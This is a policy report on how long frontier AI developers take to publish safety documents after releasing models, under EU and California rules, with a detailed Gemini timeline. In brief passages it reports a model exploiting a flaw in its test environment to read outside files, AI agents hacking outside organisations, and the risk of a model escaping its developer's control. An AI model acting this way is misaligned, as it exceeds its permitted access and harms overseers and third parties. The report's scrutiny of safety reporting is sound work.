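# When frontier AI developers publish safety documents: release timing since the EU and California rules took effect

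## Safety documents at a model's release and how their delay is counted

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, usually publish a document about each new model, describing how they tested it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, what they found and which safeguards they added. The document may appear on the day the public gets the model, some weeks later, or never. In the first half of 2025, developers released several leading models before publishing the documents for them. Rules from the European Union and California have since taken effect, and outsiders can use publication dates as an indication of whether developers have changed their habits. The dates need careful interpretation because a model can have several release dates and a document can have several publication dates.

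### The documents

The model card is the oldest of these forms. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a short document to accompany a trained model, with separate test results for the groups of people and the conditions that matter to its intended use. Their two sample cards covered one model that detects smiling faces and another that detects toxic comments. Developers of large language models kept the name but changed the contents. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes a card on its *Model cards* page as a simple, structured overview of a model's design and evaluation. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) states that the purpose is to provide essential information, including known limitations and safety performance.

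A system card is usually much longer. The word "system" once distinguished the whole product from the model alone, since a product combines a model with data, filters and other software, and some risks come from the combination. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising that idea. In current use, a system card is a developer's public report on how it tested a model for safety and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, from cyberattack skills to the model's welfare. It includes some findings unfavourable to the company. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and it disclosed that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read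 files outside it.

The terms "system card" and "model card" overlap. Fortune (2025) treated them as names for the same safety report in an April article about a missing Google document, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) classes both as model reports. A document's title is therefore a poor guide to how much it contains.

A safety framework is a standing policy that covers all of a developer's frontier models. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Google's framework is based on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of the framework, the first from 17 May 2024 and the latest from 17 April 2026. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible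 Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A framework can predate a model by years, so its date is little help in determining whether the public had the results for that model in time.

Those results go into a framework report, if the developer writes one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares test results with the thresholds for each risk area. In cybersecurity, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. These results met an "alert threshold", a warning line below the critical level, but Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level.

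The matching model card summarizes the conclusion. Samadi (2026) compares eight release documents in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* and argues that the card's statement about critical levels is meaningful only when read with the longer report. Using two documents also affects dating, because a developer can publish the short one on release day and the informative one later. Anthropic instead puts its framework results inside the system card, so both are published together.

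### Readers, and why the order matters

Few people will read a 200-page document before they try a chatbot. Samadi names regulators, researchers and journalists among the audience for safety documents, and *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) adds hospitals, schools and public agencies, which cannot see a model's risks when its documentation is poor. Other readers get the contents second-hand. Anthropic (2026) publishes plain-language summaries of its system cards on its Transparency Hub. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns 28 cards from nine developers into trading cards, which visitors can use to compare models and look for gaps in the companies' disclosures.

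A late safety document is less useful to people deciding whether to use a model. A hospital that adopts a model in its first week, for example, cannot take account of a limitation that the developer describes in the fourth. Lateness also weakens the document as a check on the developer. Samadi reads system cards as part of the public justification for a release, in which the developer explains what it tested, which threshold applied and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. If the developer publishes that reasoning weeks after the model, outsiders can criticise it only once the release decision has taken effect. It is also harder for them to tell whether the developer finished its tests before the launch or in the weeks after.

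When a model is released without a safety document, outsiders have to do the testing. The essay *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* proposes a standing team of one to three people to run existing tests for dangerous capabilities and scheming on every major model that comes out without a substantive system card. The team could supply some of the missing evidence, but it could start only after the model was public.

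The essay *Attaching requirements to model releases* predicts that if safety documents are tied to release day, companies will press their safety staff to rush the work and quality will suffer. It would allow some information to come after a set delay or in the next quarterly report. This is reasonable for long analyses of catastrophic risk, which may not change much between models. The argument is weaker for the basic facts a user needs on the first day, such as known limitations and the safeguards in place. Still, it is a reason not to treat publication dates as a measure of quality, since a careful card that comes three weeks late may be worth more than a hasty one on release day.

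Developers began publishing safety documents on release day as a custom, when no law required it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 helped establish the genre, in Samadi's account. In July 2023 several leading companies voluntarily committed to publish reports for significant new public releases, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group that included OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI pledged to publish safety frameworks. The text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents. By July 2025 Fortune (2025) was calling the system card an industry standard that leading laboratories typically release alongside their models. California's legislature, in the findings of SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, credited the major developers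 with making framework publication a voluntary best practice, but added that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### Counting the delay

Documentation delay is the number of days from the public's first access to a model to the first public version of its safety document. A document with a delay of zero or less counts as same-day, even if the model went live in the morning and the document followed in the evening. The count could start or end at other events, and some of those choices would make the developer look better.

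The delay can be counted from as many as four points in a launch: the announcement, access for selected users, a public preview (a release with a label such as "experimental" or "preview"), and general availability, when the developer drops the label and offers a finished product. The announcement is too early, since nobody outside the company can use the model yet. Access for selected users is a harder case. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card on 7 April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to chosen partners. A delay counted from public access would therefore have no start date. Under SB 53, by contrast, a third party's access counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

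Whether delay is counted from preview or from general availability makes a large difference. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, quotes Google's announcement that its next detailed technical report would come after the Gemini 2.5 models became generally available. Waiting makes some sense, because a preview may change before the final version and its card can go out of date. But people use previews for real work in the meantime, and a model may never leave that stage. According to a footnote on Google's list of model cards, Gemini 2.0 Pro was released only as an experimental model, and the list has no card for it. If delay were counted from general availability, a model like this could never have a late document.

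The delay should be counted to the day the first version of a safety document was published, because that is when readers first had something to read. The document must be about the model in question, and a launch post with a few lines on safety is not enough. Developers revise these documents later, and changes made in place can be confusing. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card, the model that the card formerly called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" is now called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", and the old name, with the suffix "(05-06)", now refers to a newer version. Someone who opens only the latest file cannot tell what it contained a month earlier. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda and later updates as separate entries, which makes it easier to distinguish the original card from what came after.

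A hypothetical case shows how much these choices matter. A developer opens a public preview on 1 March, publishes the model card on 23 March and moves the model to general availability on 1 May. The card is 22 days late if counted from the preview but 39 days early if counted from general availability, so the developer could truthfully describe it as ahead of schedule. Suppose the developer then corrects a table in the card on 10 May and replaces the original date on its website with the new one. A reader who takes the new date for the publication date would wrongly count the card as 70 days late from the preview, or 9 days late from general availability.

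| Start of the count | End: first version, 23 March | End: latest update, 10 May |
|---|---|---|
| Public preview, 1 March | 22 days late | 70 days late |
| General availability, 1 May | 39 days early | 9 days late |

By the definition above, the delay is 22 days.

Google's list has a column headed "Published or updated date", and every date in it follows the word "Updated". The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro reads 27 June 2025. Such a date, if accurate, shows that some version of the card existed by that day, but not when the first version was published. An "updated" date some weeks after launch is equally consistent with a card that was published at launch and later changed, and with a card that was new that day. A date that matches the launch day is better evidence that the card was published at launch, but it isn't proof, because the developer supplied the date, and a date on a page or cover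 doesn't record when the file went online. Some dates are too imprecise to help. The cover of the Gemini 3 Pro framework report, for example, gives only "November 2025".

Web archives can settle many of these cases because they save copies of pages and record when they made each one. A copy that includes the card proves that the card was public by then, and an earlier copy of the same page without it suggests that the developer had not yet posted it there. Two such copies made a day apart fix the date almost exactly. Old copies also preserve dates that a developer has since overwritten. For example, Anthropic's Transparency Hub now carries the date 2 October 2026, but a stored copy of the page from Anthropic (2025) reads "Last updated June 3, 2025" and opens with Claude 4.

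The method has gaps because an archive may have no copy from the relevant week, and pages move. Google's model cards used to be at a different web address, so their early history has to be looked up there. News reports can fill some of the gaps. Fortune's article of 9 April 2025 is good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had launched in late March, still had no model card at that point. Developers could make this research unnecessary by showing when each document was published and last updated. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page, for example, gives 21 May 2024 as the publication date and 7 February 2025 as the date of the last update, with a note on what changed.

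### Four dates

Any change in developers' timing has to be set against the dates on which the rules arrived.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin to apply to providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU duties begin |

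The two EU dates are a year apart by design. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that developers had to comply during that year, while the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, relied on information from developers and on "technical compliance dialogues". Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's notice, confirms that fines became possible only at the end of the year. A developer that began publishing on time in the autumn of 2025 was therefore under a legal duty that the Commission could not yet enforce with a fine.

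California's law also makes release dates harder to interpret, because it was signed before it took effect. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) announced the signing on 29 September, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), another law firm's summary, gave 1 January 2026 as the effective date. Developers thus had three months' notice that they would have to publish a report by the time they deployed a new frontier model. A same-day card from November 2025 may reflect early preparation for the law or the old custom, and the date alone doesn't show which.

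## What EU and California law require by the day of release

The EU and California both tie a safety document to the release of a new model. California requires developers to publish a report before or at deployment. In the EU, the main document goes to the AI Office, and a developer can meet its obligations without publishing anything about the model's safety on release day.

### What the AI Act asks for

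The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. Article 53 applies to nearly all such models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models in capability and could do serious harm on a large scale. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Frontier models generally fall under both articles.

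Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including one based outside the EU. The deadline therefore depends on when the model reaches the EU market. A developer that released a model in the United States in March and in the EU in May would owe no release-day document under the EU rules until May. The Act counts free supply as well as paid supply, and its definition has no exception for previews, so calling a release "experimental" probably doesn't postpone the deadline.

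Article 53 requires technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the content used in training. Only the training summary has to be public, and it covers data, not safety tests. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the voluntary code that the EU offers as a way to meet these duties. Under the code's transparency chapter, signatories must have the technical documentation ready when they place a model on the market, but they give it to the AI Office only on request. Companies that build on the model receive the parts meant for them, and signatories normally have 14 days to answer their further questions. Signatories have to post only contact information for such requests on their websites, though the chapter encourages them to consider publishing more.

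Article 53 also has an exemption for models released under a free and open-source licence. Their providers do not have to produce the technical documentation or the information for other companies, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Article 55 is closer to what a system card covers. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission says providers must also notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The release-day deadline for a safety report comes from the Code of Practice, not from Article 55.

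### The Model Report

The Code appeared on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the EU duties began to apply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared it, and the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed it as an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Providers who don't sign must still comply, but have to show it some other way.

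*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the safety commitments. The central document is the Safety and Security Model Report, which a signatory creates before placing the model on the market. Measure 7.7 requires the signatory to give the AI Office access to the report "by the time" of that placement, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The signatory can send the report through a secure channel or supply a public link, so it can meet the deadline without publishing the report.

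A developer might prefer the secure channel partly because competitors would want to see its development plans and attackers could use some of the other information in the report. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must also describe the developer's safeguards, their limitations and its security measures, and outline how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months.

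The Code lets a signatory deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory provides an interim report "without delay". The interim report must justify the judgement that the model's systemic risks are acceptable and describe any material changes the model brings to the wider risk landscape. It need not contain the detailed test results, the samples or the outside evaluators' reports. The AI Office may therefore receive the developer's argument for release at launch and most of the supporting evidence about three weeks later.

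This extension applies only to delivering the report. Under Measure 1.2, the signatory must still complete a full assessment of systemic risk before the model goes on the market. In principle, that removes the doubt a late public card raises about whether the developer finished its tests before launch, but only the AI Office can check, because outsiders see neither the interim report nor the final one.

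A signatory must approve its safety framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The AI Office should therefore have the framework at least about a week before launch. After launch, the signatory must update the Model Report when something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or a change in the model's abilities. If the signatory itself makes the change, for instance through further training, it must complete the update before users get the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also give the AI Office a new report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace the current one within a month.

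Developers have to publish little of this material. Measure 10.2 commits signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A published summary of a Model Report must describe the assessment results and safeguards at a high level, but the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards. Developers do not need to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

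Measure 10.2 sets no date for publishing a summary, so one that appears two months after the model could still satisfy it. This holds even if a summary is always necessary, which one could argue on the grounds that outside scrutiny always helps in assessing risk. That reading would make the necessity condition redundant, however, and the exemption for similarly safe models suggests that the drafters expected some reports to stay private.

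The EU rules mostly leave it to developers whether and when to publish a system card, so a missing card is not evidence that a developer broke the rules. A card published on release day also doesn't show that the AI Office received the developer's Model Report on time.

### Who signed the Code

As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Many of these will never have to produce a Model Report, because the safety chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

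xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the company accepted that part of the Code promotes safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. For release timing, this partial signature counts almost as much as a full one, since the chapter that xAI accepted is the one with the Model Report and its deadline.

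Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* on the eve of the EU start date. The list of signatories also includes no Chinese developer, though absence is weaker evidence of a decision than Meta's open refusal. All these companies still fall under Articles 53 and 55 if they place models on the EU market. But they have not promised to deliver a Model Report by release day, and the Commission would have to judge whatever else they offer as proof of compliance.

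### The EU amendment of July 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those in certain regulated products. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) cite delays in preparing technical standards for those systems.

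Neither that reason nor the postponement applies to general-purpose models. None of the 43 points in the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Article 53, Article 55 or Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models. The law firm Steptoe also concludes, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, that the regulation neither suspends nor defers the obligations for these models.

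The amendment affects the Code by replacing Article 56(6), under which the Commission and the AI Board monitor codes of practice. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 and publish its conclusion, but the new paragraph omits the sentence that let the Commission approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. The Code's deadlines therefore remain commitments by the companies that signed it, and the Commission has lost one way it might have extended them to a company that didn't sign, such as Meta.

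### California's transparency report

California's rule is simpler than the EU's. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its public website "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. The law provides for no grace period or interim report.

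The basic report can be very short. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these is a test result. The release date helps anyone measuring the delay between release and publication, but the developer need not state when it published the report.

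Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. A report can therefore be complete without covering bias, privacy or ordinary errors.

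A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent and sister companies, so a laboratory with modest sales still counts as large if its corporate group exceeds the threshold. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. To address opponents' concerns, legislators raised the threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

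Developers can comply with California law by publishing the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card", instead of a separate report. This lets them comply through an existing custom, and it makes the date of a system card legally important in a way that it isn't in the EU. The card must contain the listed items, so a large developer that published one on release day without the required risk summaries would not fulfil its duty. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

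All of this depends on whether the model is a "frontier model", a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. For example, if a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The finished model is therefore a frontier model, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold by itself. If the developer then makes a small update, the earlier operations still count, so the new version is also a frontier model.

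The duty does not apply to a model trained from scratch with less computing power, however capable it is. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is covered, because only the developer knows how much computing power it used in total. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, taking into account how easily outsiders could verify whether a model is covered.

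A developer must publish a new report for an existing model only when it changes the model substantially, and the law doesn't define "substantial." Instead, a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is large enough to require disclosure, and it must then follow what it wrote. For models that developers update every few weeks, disputes over a missing report may depend largely on the threshold the developer set.

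The law's definition of deployment is less open to interpretation. It covers any release to a third party, except access meant mainly for development or testing, and doesn't mention previews, general availability or the number of users. On a plain reading, a new frontier model therefore requires a report on the first day of a public preview or of a launch limited to paying business customers. A developer that uses a model only inside the company has not deployed it. Large developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from such use, by default every three months.

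A developer can meet the Code's deadlines and still miss California's for the same launch. Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code releases a frontier model in California and the EU on a Monday. It sends the AI Office an interim report that day and the full Model Report 15 business days later, and it publishes its system card one week after launch. If the AI Office accepts that the developer acted in good faith, it has met the Code's deadlines. It is a week late in California unless it published the required information elsewhere by Monday.

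New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier developers, but California's requirements took effect first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

### Penalties and the enforcement record

The maximum fine in the EU is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini. In California, the maximum is $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek this fine, and only from a large frontier developer.

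A developer that publishes a document late does not automatically owe either sum. California's penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and a smaller frontier developer must publish the basic report but faces no civil penalty under the law for publishing it late. In the EU, a signatory that misses the Code's deadline has broken a voluntary commitment, but the Commission could fine it only after finding a breach of the Act itself. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

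Until August 2027, the EU powers, including fines, also don't apply to models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* repeats the Commission's explanation that the rules become enforceable after one year for new models and after two years for existing ones. The existing models include those whose late documents drew complaints in the first half of 2025.

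By early December 2026, no authority in the EU or California appears to have taken public action over a late safety document. An AI Office official told Tech Policy Press that the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Those questions could cover when a Model Report arrived, but neither the requests nor the answers are public.

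The publicly known cases concern incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised further questions from the Commission to the two companies about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Uuk also described an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers asked EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about themselves, including their computing power and test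 results.

California's Attorney General had announced no known case over a late or missing transparency report by the same date. An informal inquiry could have taken place without becoming public.

The table lists the documents due around a release. For the Code, the last column gives the date the underlying EU duties began to apply.

| Law or code | Document | Audience | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
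| AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documentation | AI Office, on request | Ready at EU market placement | 2 August 2025 |
| Code of Practice, Measure 7.7 | Model Report | AI Office | By EU market placement, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | 2 August 2025 |
| Code of Practice, Measure 10.2 | Summary of the Model Report | Public, where necessary for systemic risk | None stated | 2 August 2025 |
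| SB 53 | Transparency report, with risk summaries from large developers | Public | Before or at deployment | 1 January 2026 |

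## Google: from the late Gemini 2.5 Pro card to the Gemini 4 reports

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-known case of a late safety document. Google opened the model to the public in March 2025, published a short card three weeks later and took about three months to produce a full technical report. But between August 2025 and October 2026, Google appears to have published a card on launch day for each major Gemini model, although critics dispute this for one week in February 2026. The dates of any safety documents for its two newest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, are still uncertain.

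### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, probably on 25 March, judging by the version name "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". Google promoted it as its most capable model and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but did not publish a model card with it.

On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that model cards and a report with more safety information were "forthcoming". A week later there was still no card. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared the omission with three promises Google had made. Under the White House commitments of July 2023, Google's reports on new models had to include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. In October 2023 it accepted a G7 code of conduct that called for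 public reporting of a system's capabilities and limitations. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 it promised transparency about its risk assessments and about any role governments or other outsiders played in them.

The first card is dated 16 April, 22 days after 25 March. Google had promised the card before Fortune's article appeared, so the article can't have prompted the decision to write it, though Fortune's questions may have hurried the work. In its table of model cards, Google DeepMind also dates the Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite card 10 April and the Gemini 2.0 Flash card 15 April. All three dates fall within a week of the article, but the two cards for older models may be revisions of earlier ones.

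The new card was six pages long and left out much of what critics wanted to see. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon", and a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) describes his two possible explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the launch, or even by mid-April, or it might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until every Google user had the model.

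A later version of the card gives some support to the first explanation. By 9 May, Google had added the results of tests under its safety framework. The model reached none of the critical capability levels, but it reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. In response, Google planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. The public had been using the model for more than three weeks, and possibly for as long as 45 days, before Google disclosed that it had reached the threshold.

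Google also wrote in the May card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. This suggests that Google relied on the older model's results when it released Gemini 2.5, and ran some dangerous-capability tests on the new model later. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Google gave no dates for those tests, and its spokesperson had said that other safety evaluations took place before the launch.

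The technical report was available by 26 June, when Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) referred readers to it. That was 93 days after the public first got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Pro model was not yet generally available when Google updated its card on 9 May, so the report came at most seven weeks after general availability. Fortune later overstated this gap when it wrote that the longer report came months after the "full version" of the model.

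### The preview argument

Google told Fortune that any suggestion that it had gone back on its promises was "inaccurate". It held that a short card could appear during the preview, while the detailed report would wait for general availability and cover the whole model family.

Google replaced the March preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on or about 6 May and repeated some of its cybersecurity tests on the new version. A long report published in March would therefore have needed revising within six weeks. But the May card shows that such a revision is manageable. Google put the results for the two versions in adjacent columns and explained which tests it had repeated. It could have published the March results in March and added a column later.

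The preview label was also a poor guide to how many people could use the model. Google offered it with some limits on use through Google Labs and AI Studio, its website for developers, but was also making it widely available to college students in the United States. The White House pledge, as Fortune quoted it, applied to major public releases and contained no exception for previews. Google alone decided when a model became generally available, so it could postpone its own deadline for the detailed report.

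Bankston warned that the plan to publish one detailed report per family might also lead Google to stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as models adapted for coding or cybersecurity. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably.

### The lawmakers' letter

In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they objected to the delay, to the lack of detail about outside testing in the first card and to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies had tested the model.

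The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, and to publish safety evaluation reports on a set timeline for every future release. They also asked it to name the government agencies and independent groups involved in testing and give the exact dates of their work.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The spokesperson added that the UK government's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. In April, Google had not answered when Fortune asked whether the institute had evaluated the model.

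The card came out after the model, but it is less clear whether Google broke a commitment, because none of the passages that Fortune quoted from the three pledges includes a deadline. On a strict reading, Google promised to publish certain information and eventually published much of it. The lawmakers' reading fits the purpose of the pledges better, since a late document is less useful to people choosing a model. Their proposed definition of deployment would have removed the ambiguity.

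### Releases since August 2025

The table gives the dates of the first public access and the first known safety document for each major release. Subscriber-only access counts as public, but access for selected partners does not.

| Model | Public access | First document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | Probably none |
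| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026, as part of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card | 7 days, if both used the same model |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Mid-October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | Probably none |
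| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | Not established | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | Not established | Unknown |

Many of these dates come from Google's table of cards, which lists only the date each card was last updated. Using that date for Gemini 2.5 Pro would give a delay of 94 days instead of 22, but the dates for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash match their launch days.

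Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was a version of Gemini 2.5 that explored several possible solutions to a problem at once. Google DeepMind dated its card 1 August 2025, one day before the EU duties began to apply and four weeks before Fortune reported on the lawmakers' letter. The company wrote in the card "We are releasing Gemini Deep Think" with a set of safeguards, so it evidently prepared the card for the launch.

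Unlike the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card, the Deep Think card included full framework results, but it left one conclusion unfinished. Google judged that the model knew enough about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to meet an alert threshold. It needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level, at which it could significantly help someone with few resources cause mass casualties. Google released the model with extra safeguards in the meantime. The card was apparently on time, but its most important finding came more than three months later, in the November framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, where Google DeepMind wrote that later analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level.

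On 18 November 2025, someone outside Google saved a copy of Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and noted that Google had posted the file and then withdrawn it. The note is timed 13:16 in central Europe, a few hours before the expected release, so Google had written the card before the launch and briefly made it public, perhaps by accident. The entry in Google's table has the same date. The separate framework report was online by 19 November, so the detailed results came at most a day after the model, compared with weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

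Google published the documents when it released the model to the public, as the lawmakers had asked, but it did not meet their request about outside testers. In the framework report, Google referred to "third party evaluator(s)" for its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests without naming them or dating their work. The commentator thezvi found this disappointing and argued that known testers should be able to confirm the basic facts at the time of release. Dates would also help answer Bankston's question about Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a card published on launch day doesn't show when the company finished its tests.

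### The disputed week in February 2026

On 12 February 2026, Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, the successor to the previous summer's Deep Think model. TestingCatalog (2026) reported that subscribers to Google's premium plan, AI Ultra, could use it immediately. Google also gave a limited group of researchers, engineers and businesses early access through its API, which lets other software use the model. Seven days later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro together with a model card.

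The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says subscribers already had the new model during those seven days, so its card was a week late. The complaint depends on whether the upgraded Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google's own account of the launch supports the complaint. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company said the "upgraded core intelligence" behind Gemini 3.1 Pro had first appeared in Deep Think the week before. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also reports a full framework evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". So the tests that best described what subscribers had been using since 12 February became public on 19 February.

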